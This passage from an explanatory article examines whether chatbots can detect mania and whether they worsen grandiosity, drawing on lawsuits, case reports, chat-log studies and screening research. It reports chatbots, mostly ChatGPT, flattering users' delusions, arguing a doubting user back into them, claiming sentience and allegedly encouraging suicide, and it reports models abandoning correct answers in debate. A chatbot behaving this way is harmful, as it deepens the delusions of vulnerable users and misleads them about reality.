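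A trained patient watches for the four to six changes that preceded their own episodes, and has already discarded those that also occur when they are well. But a chatbot with a new user has only a general list of signs, most of which describe an excited person as well as a manic one. It could learn something about the user's normal behaviour from weeks of earlier conversations, but it still wouldn't know what mania looks like in that user, who may never have had a manic episode.

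Nor does the treatment carry over. A trained patient may have an agreement with their doctor to take extra medication when the signs appear. An undiagnosed user has no such agreement and no medication. Morriss also recommends several steps that need no prescription:

- putting off impulsive actions
- cutting down the number of tasks, and taking time off work
- doing something calming
- avoiding alcohol and street drugs
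- talking to someone who can bring the person's thoughts back to reality

A chatbot can suggest all of these to anyone. They are sensible and mostly harmless, but the trials tested them together with training and access to professionals. We don't know how much they would help someone who is becoming manic alone, with only a chatbot's advice.

Users who already have a diagnosis are much more like the people in the trials, especially if they have agreed a plan with a doctor and asked the chatbot to watch for the warning signs it lists. The chatbot would then add reminders to the care they already receive. The disappointing results of ERPonline and the smartphone trials suggest that reminders alone may not help much.

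### When care is slow or absent

Most of the benefit in the trials probably depended on what happened after the patient noticed the signs. Morriss thinks a service should ideally see the patient within a week. He says a traditional community team, which meets once a week to discuss referrals and then offers an assessment a week or more later, will miss the chance to prevent a relapse.

Suppose a man loses insight two weeks after the first signs of mania. If a chatbot notices the signs as late as a carer would, he has one week left. He contacts a service that day, waits up to a week for the team's meeting and at least another week for an appointment, and by then he no longer thinks anything is wrong. If he had four weeks between the first signs and losing insight, the same service might just reach him in time.

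An undiagnosed user is likely to wait longer than this, because they have no psychiatric team to ring. Many people with a diagnosis don't have one either. In the UK, only patients with recent episodes stay in specialist care, according to Pontin and colleagues. *Treatment of the early stages of bipolar disorder* notes that people with milder highs often don't seek help.

The doctor's response also matters. Morriss warns that patients are likely to give up on the method if the professional they contact doesn't believe them. Doctors have even less reason to listen to a stranger who comes in because a chatbot suggested it, and that person may be charming and lucid for a ten-minute appointment. If the doctor finds nothing wrong, the person could go home more confident in their plan than before.

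Emergency services are a partial exception. Morriss advises patients to include one contact that is always available, such as a hospital emergency department or a 24-hour crisis team. These can deal with severe mania but are less suited to someone with only early signs, such as poor sleep and several new projects. The man in the British case arrived at an emergency department with his partner and a friend after about a week of symptoms. Where doctors are hard to reach, persuading the user to tell someone close to them may therefore help more than telling them to see a doctor.

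An appointment is worth making even if it comes too late to stop the episode. In up to 89% of people with bipolar disorder, the first episode is depression, and depression dominates the illness afterwards, so doctors can easily miss the highs. By the time of the appointment, the man may be depressed and see his earlier energy as the last time he felt well. If he has kept a note of the week when he slept three hours a night and felt wonderful, the doctor is more likely to recognise bipolar disorder. This could change the treatment, because antidepressants on their own may set off mania in people at risk of it.

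## Do chatbots make mania and grandiosity worse?

Transcripts show chatbots affirming people's grandiose beliefs for weeks at a time. It is much harder to tell whether this causes mania or makes an episode more severe or longer. Most of the evidence comes from people who came to harm. Mania also keeps people awake, talkative and full of projects, so it could cause heavy chatbot use rather than result from it.

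### The Michael Lines lawsuit

Lawsuits contain some of the most detailed accounts of mania and chatbots, but they are the weakest evidence, because the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote and want to show that the company was to blame. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 July 2026. His complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), filed by lawyers including Tech Justice Law, makes allegations that he has yet to prove.

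Lines alleges that he began using ChatGPT in 2023, at most once or twice a month, for things like meal plans and powerlifting advice. In 2024 he was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. By that autumn he was using a newer model, GPT-4o, several times a week, and had told it about his diagnosis and medication. His messages then became disjointed and turned to scripture and Mormon doctrine, although he wasn't religious.

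On a night flight to Chicago on 9 February 2025, he had a manic episode and got into an altercation with airline staff, and the plane diverted to Denver. On 1 March, he told ChatGPT that he believed he was "the son of man" but couldn't really accept it, and that he felt lost. It allegedly suggested that he might have a spiritual calling. When he said he was worried he was "just in a crazy delusion", it replied that doubt was part of the journey. Later that month it called the incident on the plane "a sign, a summons", then began to write as Jesus and promised to appear to him in person.

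Lines alleges that he lost sleep and withdrew from friends and family because of these conversations. On 28 March he attempted suicide after the chatbot sent replies that, he says, encouraged him to let go of his life. An emergency team found him unconscious, and he spent almost two weeks in hospital.

Lines says he was manic on the plane, nearly three weeks before the first affirmation his lawyers quote. Those replies can't have started the episode, though they could have deepened or prolonged it. His lawyers also allege that ChatGPT's long answers fed his interest in religion before the flight, but that interest may have been an early sign of mania. InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), which summarises a report by Ars Technica, adds that Lines says he is religious only during manic episodes.

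The most troubling allegation is that ChatGPT argued him out of his doubts. He wondered whether he was deluded, and three weeks later he told ChatGPT, "This is GPT manipulation." These may have been the last good chances to persuade him to get help before he lost insight. If the quotations are accurate and fair, ChatGPT did argue him out of his doubts, which would have been harmful whatever had started the episode. But InternetUA also reports that ChatGPT advised professional help in some conversations, so the quoted replies may not be typical.

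OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*. The company had retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It had also withdrawn an April 2025 update that made the model overly flattering, but that update can't explain the replies Lines quotes, because his suicide attempt came before it.

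Another plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin, alleges that ChatGPT caused manic episodes and delusions that put him in hospital for more than 60 days (Steakin, 2025, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*). He had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness, which suggests that ChatGPT may have played a part, but he could also have had a first episode of bipolar disorder without it, as many people do in young adulthood.

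### Allan Brooks's three weeks

The case of Allan Brooks is better documented than either lawsuit, because Adler read the conversations in full with Brooks's permission. Brooks was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. Hill and Freedman (2025) reported in The New York Times that in May 2025 he talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, an average of about 14 hours a day.

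Brooks came to believe he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. In an interview with Michigan Public (2026), he recalled ChatGPT telling him that he had a unique perspective and that his maths could break encryption. He thought that he had found a message from aliens and that the maths had made ChatGPT sentient. His discovery could supposedly also power a levitation beam and a force-field vest.

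Adler found in the transcripts that ChatGPT had built up these beliefs. It told Brooks that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. Brooks later complained to OpenAI that ChatGPT had also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws.

Adler then ran some of the conversation through classifiers, programs that label text automatically. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and released them to the public, according to Futurism. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

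These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside results for ordinary conversations, because a classifier that counts friendly encouragement as agreement might also give high scores to a chat about gardening. Still, the transcripts contain extreme flattery, and OpenAI already had software that could detect it. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes Adler as saying that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on conversations at the time.

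Brooks's delusion ended after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm he had suffered. After an exchange with an automated screener, he received advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote twice more and again got generic replies. According to Nolan, the experience left Brooks worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

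Brooks was clearly grandiose, but there is less reason to think he was manic. He spent fourteen hours a day at a keyboard, which could be a sign of mania but could also be explained by his belief that the world was in danger and only he could save it. He also recovered after getting a second opinion, which rarely ends a manic episode. His case is good evidence that a chatbot can feed grandiose beliefs in a person with no history of mental illness, but it is little evidence of whether a chatbot can bring on the sleeplessness, energy and racing thoughts of a manic episode.

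### What doctors have recorded

Medical case reports are stronger evidence about mania, because a doctor has examined the patient and looked for other causes. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the US tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

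Neither the student nor his family had a history of mental illness, and his doctors found no physical illness or drug use. This rules out drugs as the cause, whereas they remain a possible cause in the British case, where the man had taken several shortly before he became manic. But the student, like Irwin, was at a common age for a first episode, and anyone can lose sleep over a thesis. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time. Manic episodes usually end whether or not the person uses a chatbot, so we can't tell from his recovery what caused the episode.

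*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olsen and colleagues reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. That figure covers harm to mental health in general, so it doesn't show how many people's mania got worse.

Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from the total either, because psychiatrists record chatbot use only if someone brings it up, and many patients are never asked. To learn about mania from such notes, researchers would need to separate patients who were already manic when they started using a chatbot heavily from those who became manic afterwards. Few psychiatrists are likely to have recorded the dates precisely enough.

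### The Stanford study of 19 people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues, whose research is behind the Stanford policy recommendations on flattery, studied the conversations themselves. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they used a survey, advertised online and by word of mouth, to recruit people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Journalists referred some participants, and the Human Line Project, which supports people whom AI has harmed emotionally, also provided logs. The final sample was 19 people and 391,562 messages, 81% of which came from chats with GPT-4o.

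The researchers first read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 28 codes, or labels, for what a message might contain.

| Category | Number of codes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6 | The chatbot affirms the user, dismisses counter-evidence or gives the user's ideas grand significance |
| Attachment | 4 | Either side expresses romantic interest or friendship |
| Self-harm and violence | 8 | The user has such thoughts, and the chatbot discourages, acknowledges or assists them |
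| Delusional content | 8 | Either side endorses implausible beliefs or treats the chatbot as conscious |
| The user's mental health | 2 | The user feels isolated or mentions a diagnosis |

The study's codes don't cover sleep, energy or elated mood, so it can't show which users were manic. Its closest measure of grandiosity is how often the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation.

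There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored how well the code fitted. To check its scores, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing the model's answers. The model matched their majority view 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.57 between the model and the researchers, compared with 0.61 among the researchers.

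The model's labels are therefore good enough to estimate rough overall rates, but not to judge any single message. They were also much more reliable for some codes than for others. For the code covering the chatbot's claims to abilities it didn't have, agreement between the model and the humans was only 0.08, barely better than chance.

The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of chatbot messages with at least one form of sycophancy, more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and in four the user seemed to believe they had supernatural powers.

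The study's lack of a comparison group limits it more than its size does. The researchers didn't collect logs from heavy users who weren't harmed, so we can't tell whether 37.5% is unusual. GPT-4o may have inflated everyone's ideas about as often, and most people may have ignored it. The researchers also left out logs that showed no delusions, so we can't use the sample to estimate how often flattery leads to delusions.

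Conversations tended to go on longer after messages in which the chatbot gave the user's ideas grand significance. Praise may have kept people talking, or users who were already excited may have both attracted more praise and stayed longer. The researchers say their results are correlations.

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude for several kinds of risk, including "reality distortion", in which a chatbot could lead someone to a false picture of the world. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of them, Claude had emphatically validated a user's grandiose identity. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably. The researchers measured the potential for harm in the text and didn't follow up the users, so the study doesn't show how such replies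 affect people.

### How a feedback loop could work

Dohnány and colleagues propose that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's errors. Applied to a grandiose idea, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The user suggests that they may have made an important discovery.
2. The chatbot, which training has pushed towards agreement, affirms the idea and adds detail.
3. The user takes this as outside confirmation and states the idea more confidently.
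4. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, which now includes its own endorsement, so it is even more likely to agree.

People with a mental illness may be especially vulnerable to this because they can find it harder to test their beliefs against reality and may have fewer people around to disagree with them.

A reasonable person could also be misled. Suppose a man gives his theory a 10% chance of being right. He assumes that an honest adviser would praise a correct theory 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, so each round of praise should triple the odds that he is right. After three rounds his estimate is 75%, and after four it is 90%. His arithmetic is correct, but he has treated four replies from one chatbot as independent opinions, and if the chatbot praises nearly everything, its praise is almost no evidence that he is right. Someone who is manic may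 start at 60% and need only one or two rounds to become as confident.

This explains how a belief could grow, but mania also involves changes in sleep and energy. Even without flattery, a chatbot could contribute to a cycle of lost sleep and mania. An exciting conversation might keep someone up until 4 a.m., the lost sleep could help push them towards mania, and the extra energy could keep them talking the next night. It is plausible that the lost sleep would contribute to mania, given the evidence that a short night can come just before it.

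Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, looked for the first kind of loop in simulated conversations. They selected people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums on subjects such as hallucinations, paranoia and feelings of unreality, and matched them with users of forums on subjects such as cooking and physics. A language model imitated each person's writing, based on five of their posts, in a 34-turn conversation with one of three chatbots. A classifier scored how closely each message resembled posts from the first set of forums.

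Scores rose steadily for the simulated users based on people from those forums, by an average of 233% relative to the comparison users, whose scores stayed level or fell. None of the forums was about mania. The study also had no condition in which the simulated users talked to a sceptical friend or kept writing alone. A model told to imitate a paranoid person might become more paranoid over 34 turns whoever it was talking to.

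In a more informative part of the experiment, the researchers adjusted the chatbots' replies according to the simulated user's current score, and the scores rose much less. Only the replies differed, so they must have affected what the simulated users wrote next. This supports the idea of a loop, but only for the language of software that imitates people. The researchers make no clinical claims.

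### Does mania cause the heavy use?

The main alternative explanation is that people talk to chatbots for hours because they are becoming manic. Known symptoms of mania could account for this. Someone who sleeps three hours a night has more time to type, racing thoughts lead to more messages, and grandiose ideas give the person something to write about. A chatbot is also available when everyone else is asleep. A generation ago, the same person might have filled notebooks or called strangers.

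If manic people use chatbots more than others do, heavy use and mania could be strongly linked even if chatbots did no harm. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users are manic, and half of them talk to the chatbot for hours a day, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Then 4.8% of heavy users are manic, but only 0.6% of the others. Heavy users are more than eight times as likely to be manic, even though the chatbot has made nobody ill. For the same reason, OpenAI's weekly estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania can't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

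Heavy chatbot use before a manic episode doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. In the case Østergaard described, the heavy use came before the mania was obvious, but a sudden enthusiasm for a chatbot could be an early sign of an episode. Stress, drugs or lost sleep could also cause both the heavy use and the episode.

The rival explanation is weakest at explaining people's beliefs. Mania can make a man think he has made a great discovery, but the replies telling him he is right come from the chatbot. The transcripts in the Brooks case contain many such replies, and the Stanford logs contain thousands. It would be surprising if weeks of such replies had no effect on how firmly people held their beliefs. It is far less clear whether they also affect how long people stay manic, or whether people become manic at all.

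Both explanations can be true of the same person. Mania may begin for its own reasons and lead to long nights with a chatbot, which then reinforces the person's delusions and makes them lose more sleep. This is roughly what Lines alleges. The chatbot would then be responsible for part of the harm but not for the illness, and nobody can tell from a single case how large that part was.

### A study that could separate them

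Researchers could start by recruiting several hundred people with bipolar disorder while they were well and following them over time, recording their sleep with wristbands and, with their consent, their chatbot use. Clinicians who didn't know how much each person used chatbots would regularly assess them for mania. If people's sleep usually shortened before their chatbot use rose, mania would probably be driving the use. If the use usually rose first, chatbots would be a more likely cause, although stress or an early sign of mania that nobody had measured could still explain both.

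A randomised trial would show much more clearly whether chatbots contribute to manic episodes or whether the episodes would have happened anyway. It would be wrong to give people with bipolar disorder an especially flattering chatbot, but researchers could compare an ordinary version with a more restrained one. Random assignment should spread people who were already about to become manic evenly between the groups. If the group with the restrained version then had fewer or shorter episodes, the ordinary version must have been contributing. If there was no difference, chatbots might not worsen mania, or the restrained version might not have changed the feature that does.

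The trial could give four groups different chatbots: the ordinary one, one that doesn't flatter, one that closes at midnight, and one with both changes. This would show whether flattery or lost sleep matters more, which the existing evidence can't.

The trial would have to be large. If 20% of people using the ordinary version had a manic episode within six months, and the restrained version cut this to 15%, a simple two-group trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SmartBipolar, the largest of the Copenhagen smartphone trials, had 201 patients in total. Chatbot companies could recruit about 1,800 people far more easily than a university, and they already compare versions of their products on large numbers of users.

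However, they would need to measure the results outside the chat. People may write fewer grandiose messages to a chatbot that doesn't praise them, but still be just as manic. They may also switch to a competitor's chatbot, and their messages to the first one would then suggest that they had recovered. These changes would be much less likely to distort sleep records, clinicians' assessments and hospital admissions.

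## Can a chatbot tell mania from enthusiasm?

People often miss mania, even with questionnaires designed to detect it, so it would be unfair to expect a chatbot to be right every time. Software can find many signs of delusion in text, but some of its highest scores come from tests that don't measure mania.

### How accurate people are

The Mood Disorder Questionnaire (MDQ) is one of the most common screening tests for bipolar disorder. It has 13 yes-or-no questions about whether a person has ever had particular manic symptoms, followed by questions about whether several came at the same time and how much of a problem they caused. A person who reports at least seven symptoms usually screens positive.

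Takwoingi, Riley and Deeks (2015), in *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health*, pooled 19 studies of the Mood Disorder Questionnaire (MDQ) in mental health centres. *The Validity of the Mood Disorder Questionnaire for Screening Bipolar Disorder* (2015) pooled 21 studies of patients with mood disorders. Cantone, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *The Inaccuracy of the Mood Disorder Questionnaire for Bipolar Disorder*, tested the MDQ on a general population sample in six Italian regions.

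The MDQ screens for bipolar disorder at any time in a person's life, but a chatbot needs to detect whether someone is manic now. The Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale (Altman, Hedeker and colleagues, 1997) comes closer, with five questions about mood, self-confidence, need for sleep, talkativeness and activity over the past week. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and a total of 6 or more suggests mania or hypomania.

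| Questionnaire and people tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| MDQ, mental health centres | 65% | 79% |
| MDQ, patients with mood disorders | 62% | 85% |
| MDQ, patients with no known bipolar diagnosis | 37% | 88% |
| MDQ, general population in Italy | 43% | 96% |
| Altman scale, original study | 86% | 87% |

The MDQ does much better when the sample includes people who already know they have bipolar disorder, perhaps because they have learned to see their past highs as symptoms. A chatbot's warning would be most useful to people who haven't learned to see their highs that way.

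The question about problems also makes a large difference. *Evaluation of Mood Disorder Questionnaire (MDQ) in Patients with Mood Disorders* covers 1,487 patients in China who were being treated for depression, about a fifth of whom turned out to have bipolar disorder. The symptom questions alone caught 66% of those with bipolar disorder, but the full questionnaire caught only 22%. Many of the patients it missed may have enjoyed their highs or not noticed the problems they caused.

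The Altman scale's figures look better, but they may overstate its accuracy. *Are existing self-ratings of acute manic symptoms in adults reliable and valid?*, a systematic review, found that researchers had mostly tested such scales by comparing the average scores of groups in different moods. Manic patients can score higher on average than depressed patients even if the scale misclassifies many individuals.

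A test with high specificity can still produce many false positives when the disorder is as uncommon as this one, so Cantone and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that people who screen positive are unlikely to be false positives. They themselves cite an American survey in which about two thirds of those who screened positive didn't meet the criteria for the disorder. Many had anxiety, depression or a problem with drugs or alcohol.

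Cantone and colleagues describe others who screen positive but have no psychiatric disorder and live well. They seek out new experiences and have bursts of unusual energy, as elite athletes sometimes do around a competition. If a questionnaire that asks directly about symptoms can't distinguish these people from those who are ill, a chatbot that sees only their excited messages will also struggle to do so.

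Trained interviewers do better. In the Italian study, doctors and psychologists made the diagnoses with a semi-structured interview, which has standard questions but allows follow-ups. In earlier research, chance-corrected agreement between interviewers who used it was above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement can be much lower when experts have only text to read. In *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026), two licensed clinical psychologists read 136 transcripts of spoken diary entries by people with persecutory thoughts. They agreed 62% of the time on whether an entry contained a delusion. If each had picked half the entries at random, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. When both noticed an emotional response, they agreed on its intensity only 29% of the time.

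Although these diaries weren't about mania, the psychologists were in much the same position as software that scans a conversation. They had the words but couldn't ask questions, which a chatbot can do.

### What the writing can show

The easiest evidence of mania for a chatbot to use is what people report about their lives, such as three hours of sleep, a new car or a plan to resign. How and when they write may also help but is harder to interpret.

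The number and timing of messages are easy to measure. Forty messages between 1 and 5 a.m. suggest that someone is awake and active, but not that they feel rested. A company's servers record when each message arrives, but unless the app includes those times, the model may receive a night-long conversation with no indication that it took place at night.

Pressured speech is harder to detect in text. In person, someone with mania may talk fast and loudly, leaving no room for a reply. Typed messages have no volume, and nobody can interrupt them. The nearest equivalents are long unbroken messages, or several messages sent before the chatbot has answered the first. Plank and Zlomuzica quote the DSM's description of manic speech as full of "jokes, puns, and amusing theatricalities". They also cite older research that linked bipolar disorder to talk about power and achievement, but both kinds of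 talk are also common in sales pitches.

Software can measure jumps between topics by turning each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how similar the sentences are. Someone who moves from train times to scripture to cryptocurrency in three sentences will get low similarity scores, but so will someone who mentions three unrelated errands.

Plank and Zlomuzica used this measure and many others to study how people's language changed around a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. They searched Reddit posts from 2005 to 2023 for statements such as "I was diagnosed with bipolar", and a language model extracted the date of each diagnosis, getting about 75% of them right. The sample was 9,164 people who reported bipolar disorder, 6,173 who reported depression and 45,117 others for comparison.

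One study compared people's posts from 45 to 7 months before a bipolar diagnosis with their posts from the month of diagnosis to six months after it. Software sorted the posts into 244 topics. For 200 of these, the bipolar group changed differently from the general comparison group. Newly diagnosed people wrote more about mental illness, drugs, medication and hospitals, and less about cooking and groceries. They also wrote slightly more about astrology and alternate universes.

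Most of this looks more like the effect of a diagnosis than like mania. People who have just learned they have bipolar disorder naturally discuss it, and that topic grew more than any other, by about one standard deviation. Their posts also became more negative in tone, which fits depression or a difficult period better than elation.

Changes in how people wrote were much smaller. Most differences in coherence were between about 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Sentences within a post became slightly more alike on average, but their similarity varied more. People with bipolar disorder and people with depression both wrote longer posts, possibly because they wanted support. None of the measures of coherence, length or grammar distinguished bipolar disorder from depression.

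The study didn't test detection, so it has no sensitivity or specificity figures. The researchers couldn't tell manic periods from depressed ones, which they suggest may have hidden differences between the two illnesses. The comparison also left out the six months just before diagnosis, when many people may have been becoming ill without knowing why and when a chatbot's warning would matter most.

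### How well models read a transcript

Chen and colleagues did test detection. They gave 122 of the diary transcripts to three language models (GLM-4.6, GPT-OSS and Qwen-3) and asked which contained delusions, and of what type. The correct answers came from the two psychologists, and a third expert settled their disagreements.

The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right. A perfect score is 1. The three models' combined vote scored 0.87 for detecting whether there was a delusion and 0.78 for identifying its type.

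Models with similar F1 scores can make very different kinds of errors. In the paper, the experts found delusions in 63 entries and none in the other 59. A program that flagged every entry would have scored 0.68. GPT-OSS scored 0.87, and its totals imply that it caught 62 of the 63 but wrongly flagged 17 of the 59. Qwen-3 scored 0.84 by catching 52 and wrongly flagging 9. A company that wanted few false alarms would prefer Qwen-3, despite its lower score.

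More detailed instructions reduced the errors. When the models had only a list of delusion types, 52 to 60% of the labels they applied were correct. Adding definitions, examples and rules about when not to use a label raised this to between 67 and 75%. The same instructions made the models worse at identifying emotions, perhaps because people seldom state their feelings outright. Mood is central to mania, so developers can't assume that more detailed instructions would help models detect it.

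These results provide very little evidence about whether the models can detect grandiosity, because the experts didn't label any of the test entries as grandiose. But Qwen-3 applied the label to two of them.

One error closely resembles ChatGPT's in the British case, when it mistook partial insight for good health. A speaker in the diaries felt that people were researching them online for things to use against them, but recognised that such thoughts were irrational. The experts classified this as a persecutory delusion. GPT-OSS did too, but GLM-4.6 rejected the label on the grounds that someone who doubts a belief can't be deluded. When the researchers had the two models debate the case, GPT-OSS switched to GLM-4.6's answer.

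Debate made the models less accurate on the 31 entries where GPT-OSS and GLM-4.6 had disagreed about the type of delusion. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, because the models gave up correct answers to reach agreement. Asking several models separately and counting their votes worked better. A chatbot talking with a user has no independent votes to count, and the user is the person most likely to argue that nothing is wrong.

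### When a model learns the forum and not the illness

Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, report an F1 score of about 98% for detecting bipolar disorder in Reddit posts. The way they chose the posts is a more likely explanation for this score than a model being able to do from one post what trained psychologists struggle to do from a diary entry.

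Their roughly 23,000 positive examples come from r/bipolar, a forum about living with the disorder. The 26,000 negative examples come from forums on subjects such as depression, social anxiety, self-confidence and geopolitics. The researchers looked for phrases in which people said they had bipolar disorder, but had no clinical diagnoses to check these against. They also didn't label whether people were manic when they wrote their posts.

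When posts are labeled by forum, a model can be scored as correct without recognizing mania. Suppose someone in r/bipolar asks, "Has anyone else gained weight on lithium?" The model gets credit for flagging the post, although the writer may be calm. If someone on a geopolitics forum writes, "I haven't slept since Tuesday and I've worked out how to bring peace to the Middle East," the model gets credit for not flagging it, despite the possible signs of mania.

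Forums also differ in ways unrelated to mood. Posts in the comparison group contained about 11 times as many links and six times as many hashtags as posts from r/bipolar. A model could use these differences to guess where a post came from without learning anything about illness.

The researchers removed people who had posted in both sets of forums. This helped keep people with bipolar disorder out of the comparison group, but it also removed some of the most useful test cases. Posts by the people removed could have shown whether a model recognises someone with bipolar disorder who is writing about politics.

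Two people then read a sample of 1,006 posts and marked those with signs of extreme changes in mood, including "depressive spirals". The reported agreement scores were high, at 0.83 and 0.875. This is good evidence that readers can tell the two sets of posts apart, but not that the writers were manic, since a post about depression could also count as bipolar.

Recognising posts from r/bipolar is a different task from detecting mania. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the forum's posts come from people who are manic as they write. A model that recognised the forum's posts perfectly would score 100% on this benchmark, but if a company used it to detect mania, nine out of ten of its flags would be wrong. It might also miss every manic person who was writing about something else.

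Testing a model on new forums helps only a little. On a related dataset covering mental disorders in general, Hasan and Saquer report that the best score fell from 99.5% on familiar forums to 96% on forums not used in training. The second test was harder, but posts were still labeled according to the forum they came from.

In a direct test, clinicians would assess the same people during mania and again when they were well, and researchers would compare what those people wrote at both times. The test would also need messages from healthy people in the middle of something exciting, such as a product launch or a new romance, because a chatbot is most likely to flag these users by mistake.

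None of the three studies (of Reddit users' language, spoken diaries and forum posts) tested a consumer chatbot on people a clinician had found to be manic. Transluce's chatbot tests, described earlier, included mania, but only in simulated users scripted to have it.

Models have improved a great deal since these studies, and current ones would probably interpret the same posts and diaries more accurately. But they couldn't recover facts that a writer left out, and a higher score on forum labels wouldn't prove that a model can recognise mania.

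### Comparing people with themselves

A nurse who works nights might send a chatbot 30 messages before dawn several times a week for a year, while an accountant who normally asks two questions at lunchtime might send 30 before dawn for three nights running. A rule that counted night-time messages would flag both people, and would flag the nurse every week. Comparing each person's messages with their usual behaviour would flag only the accountant.

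Clinicians routinely compare a person's current state with their usual one, and the Altman scale builds this comparison into its questions. *Time-of-day variation in motivation for everyday behaviors* describes the scale as asking about self-esteem, sleep and talkativeness relative to the person's usual state. *Sleep disturbance as a marker of postpartum psychosis risk* cites research in which scores on the scale made an abrupt change easier to detect in people with bipolar disorder.

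Memory across chats could give a chatbot a baseline of its own. It would need to keep more than most people would think to write down:

- how often the user writes, and at what hours
- how long their messages usually are, and how often they change the subject
- what they have said about sleep, work and money
- how they normally talk about their own abilities and plans

A memory that stores only facts, such as the user's job and favourite recipes, would help little. It might record that the user is starting a company but not that it is the fourth this week. Plank and Zlomuzica averaged people's language by month, which suits research on thousands of users but can be too slow for spotting mania in one person, who can go from the first signs to losing insight in two weeks.

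The baseline can also be wrong. If someone first opens the app during an episode, the baseline will include manic behaviour as normal, and the chatbot may detect a change only when they recover or become depressed. A gradual rise over several months can shift the baseline too. People also share accounts, use several chatbots and change how they use them. Someone who has just discovered that chatbots can write software may send ten times as many messages for healthy reasons.

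A sudden change in one habit is weak evidence of mania. Several changes at once, such as less sleep, more plans and a new belief in one's own genius, are much stronger evidence, but they aren't conclusive, because a new job or romance can produce all three in a milder form. The chatbot would also need to know whether the person can stop, whether they feel tired when they do, and whether people close to them are worried.

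### Other reasons to sound manic

Many things besides mania can lead someone to write the same messages. A chatbot can easily tell some of them from mania with one more fact, though it may have to ask the user for it.

| Explanation | What it shares with mania | What may separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | Little sleep, rapid ideas, high confidence | Effects that fade as the drug wears off |
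| ADHD | Talkativeness, distraction, abandoned projects | A pattern that has lasted since childhood |
| A new baby | Broken sleep, changeable mood and energy | Exhaustion, and sleep whenever there is a chance |
| Fiction or role-play | A narrator with a mission or special powers | A calm, ordinary life outside the story |
| Religious speech | A calling, or guidance from God | A long-held belief that the person's community shares |
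| A deadline or launch | Late nights, big plans, many messages | Tiredness, and a return to normal afterwards |

None of these explanations rules out mania. Drugs can trigger an episode, as one or more probably did in the British case, and a person with ADHD can also have bipolar disorder. Comparing a user's behavior with their own past helps distinguish mania from ADHD, which is usually lifelong, but not from the effects of a stimulant, because a stimulant also changes how someone behaves the night they take it.

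Questionnaires have the same difficulty. *Critical Overview of Screening Tools for Detecting Bipolar Disorders* (Dines, Hernandorena and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which other psychiatric disorders generally raised people's scores on the Mood Disorder Questionnaire (MDQ) and a similar checklist, whether or not they had bipolar disorder. *Screening Utility of the Mood Disorder Questionnaire (MDQ) for Detecting Bipolar Disorder* (Larisa and Nastas, 2026) explains that lost sleep and shifts in mood and energy around a birth can look like hypomania, which is one reason doctors often miss bipolar disorder at that time. A chatbot would miss it too if it attributed all of a new parent's lost sleep to the baby.

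Religious language caused a few errors in Chen and colleagues' test. Each of the three models labelled one or two diary entries as religious delusions, while the experts used that label for none. The numbers are too small to give an error rate, but developers of a chatbot with many religious users would need to know how often this happens.

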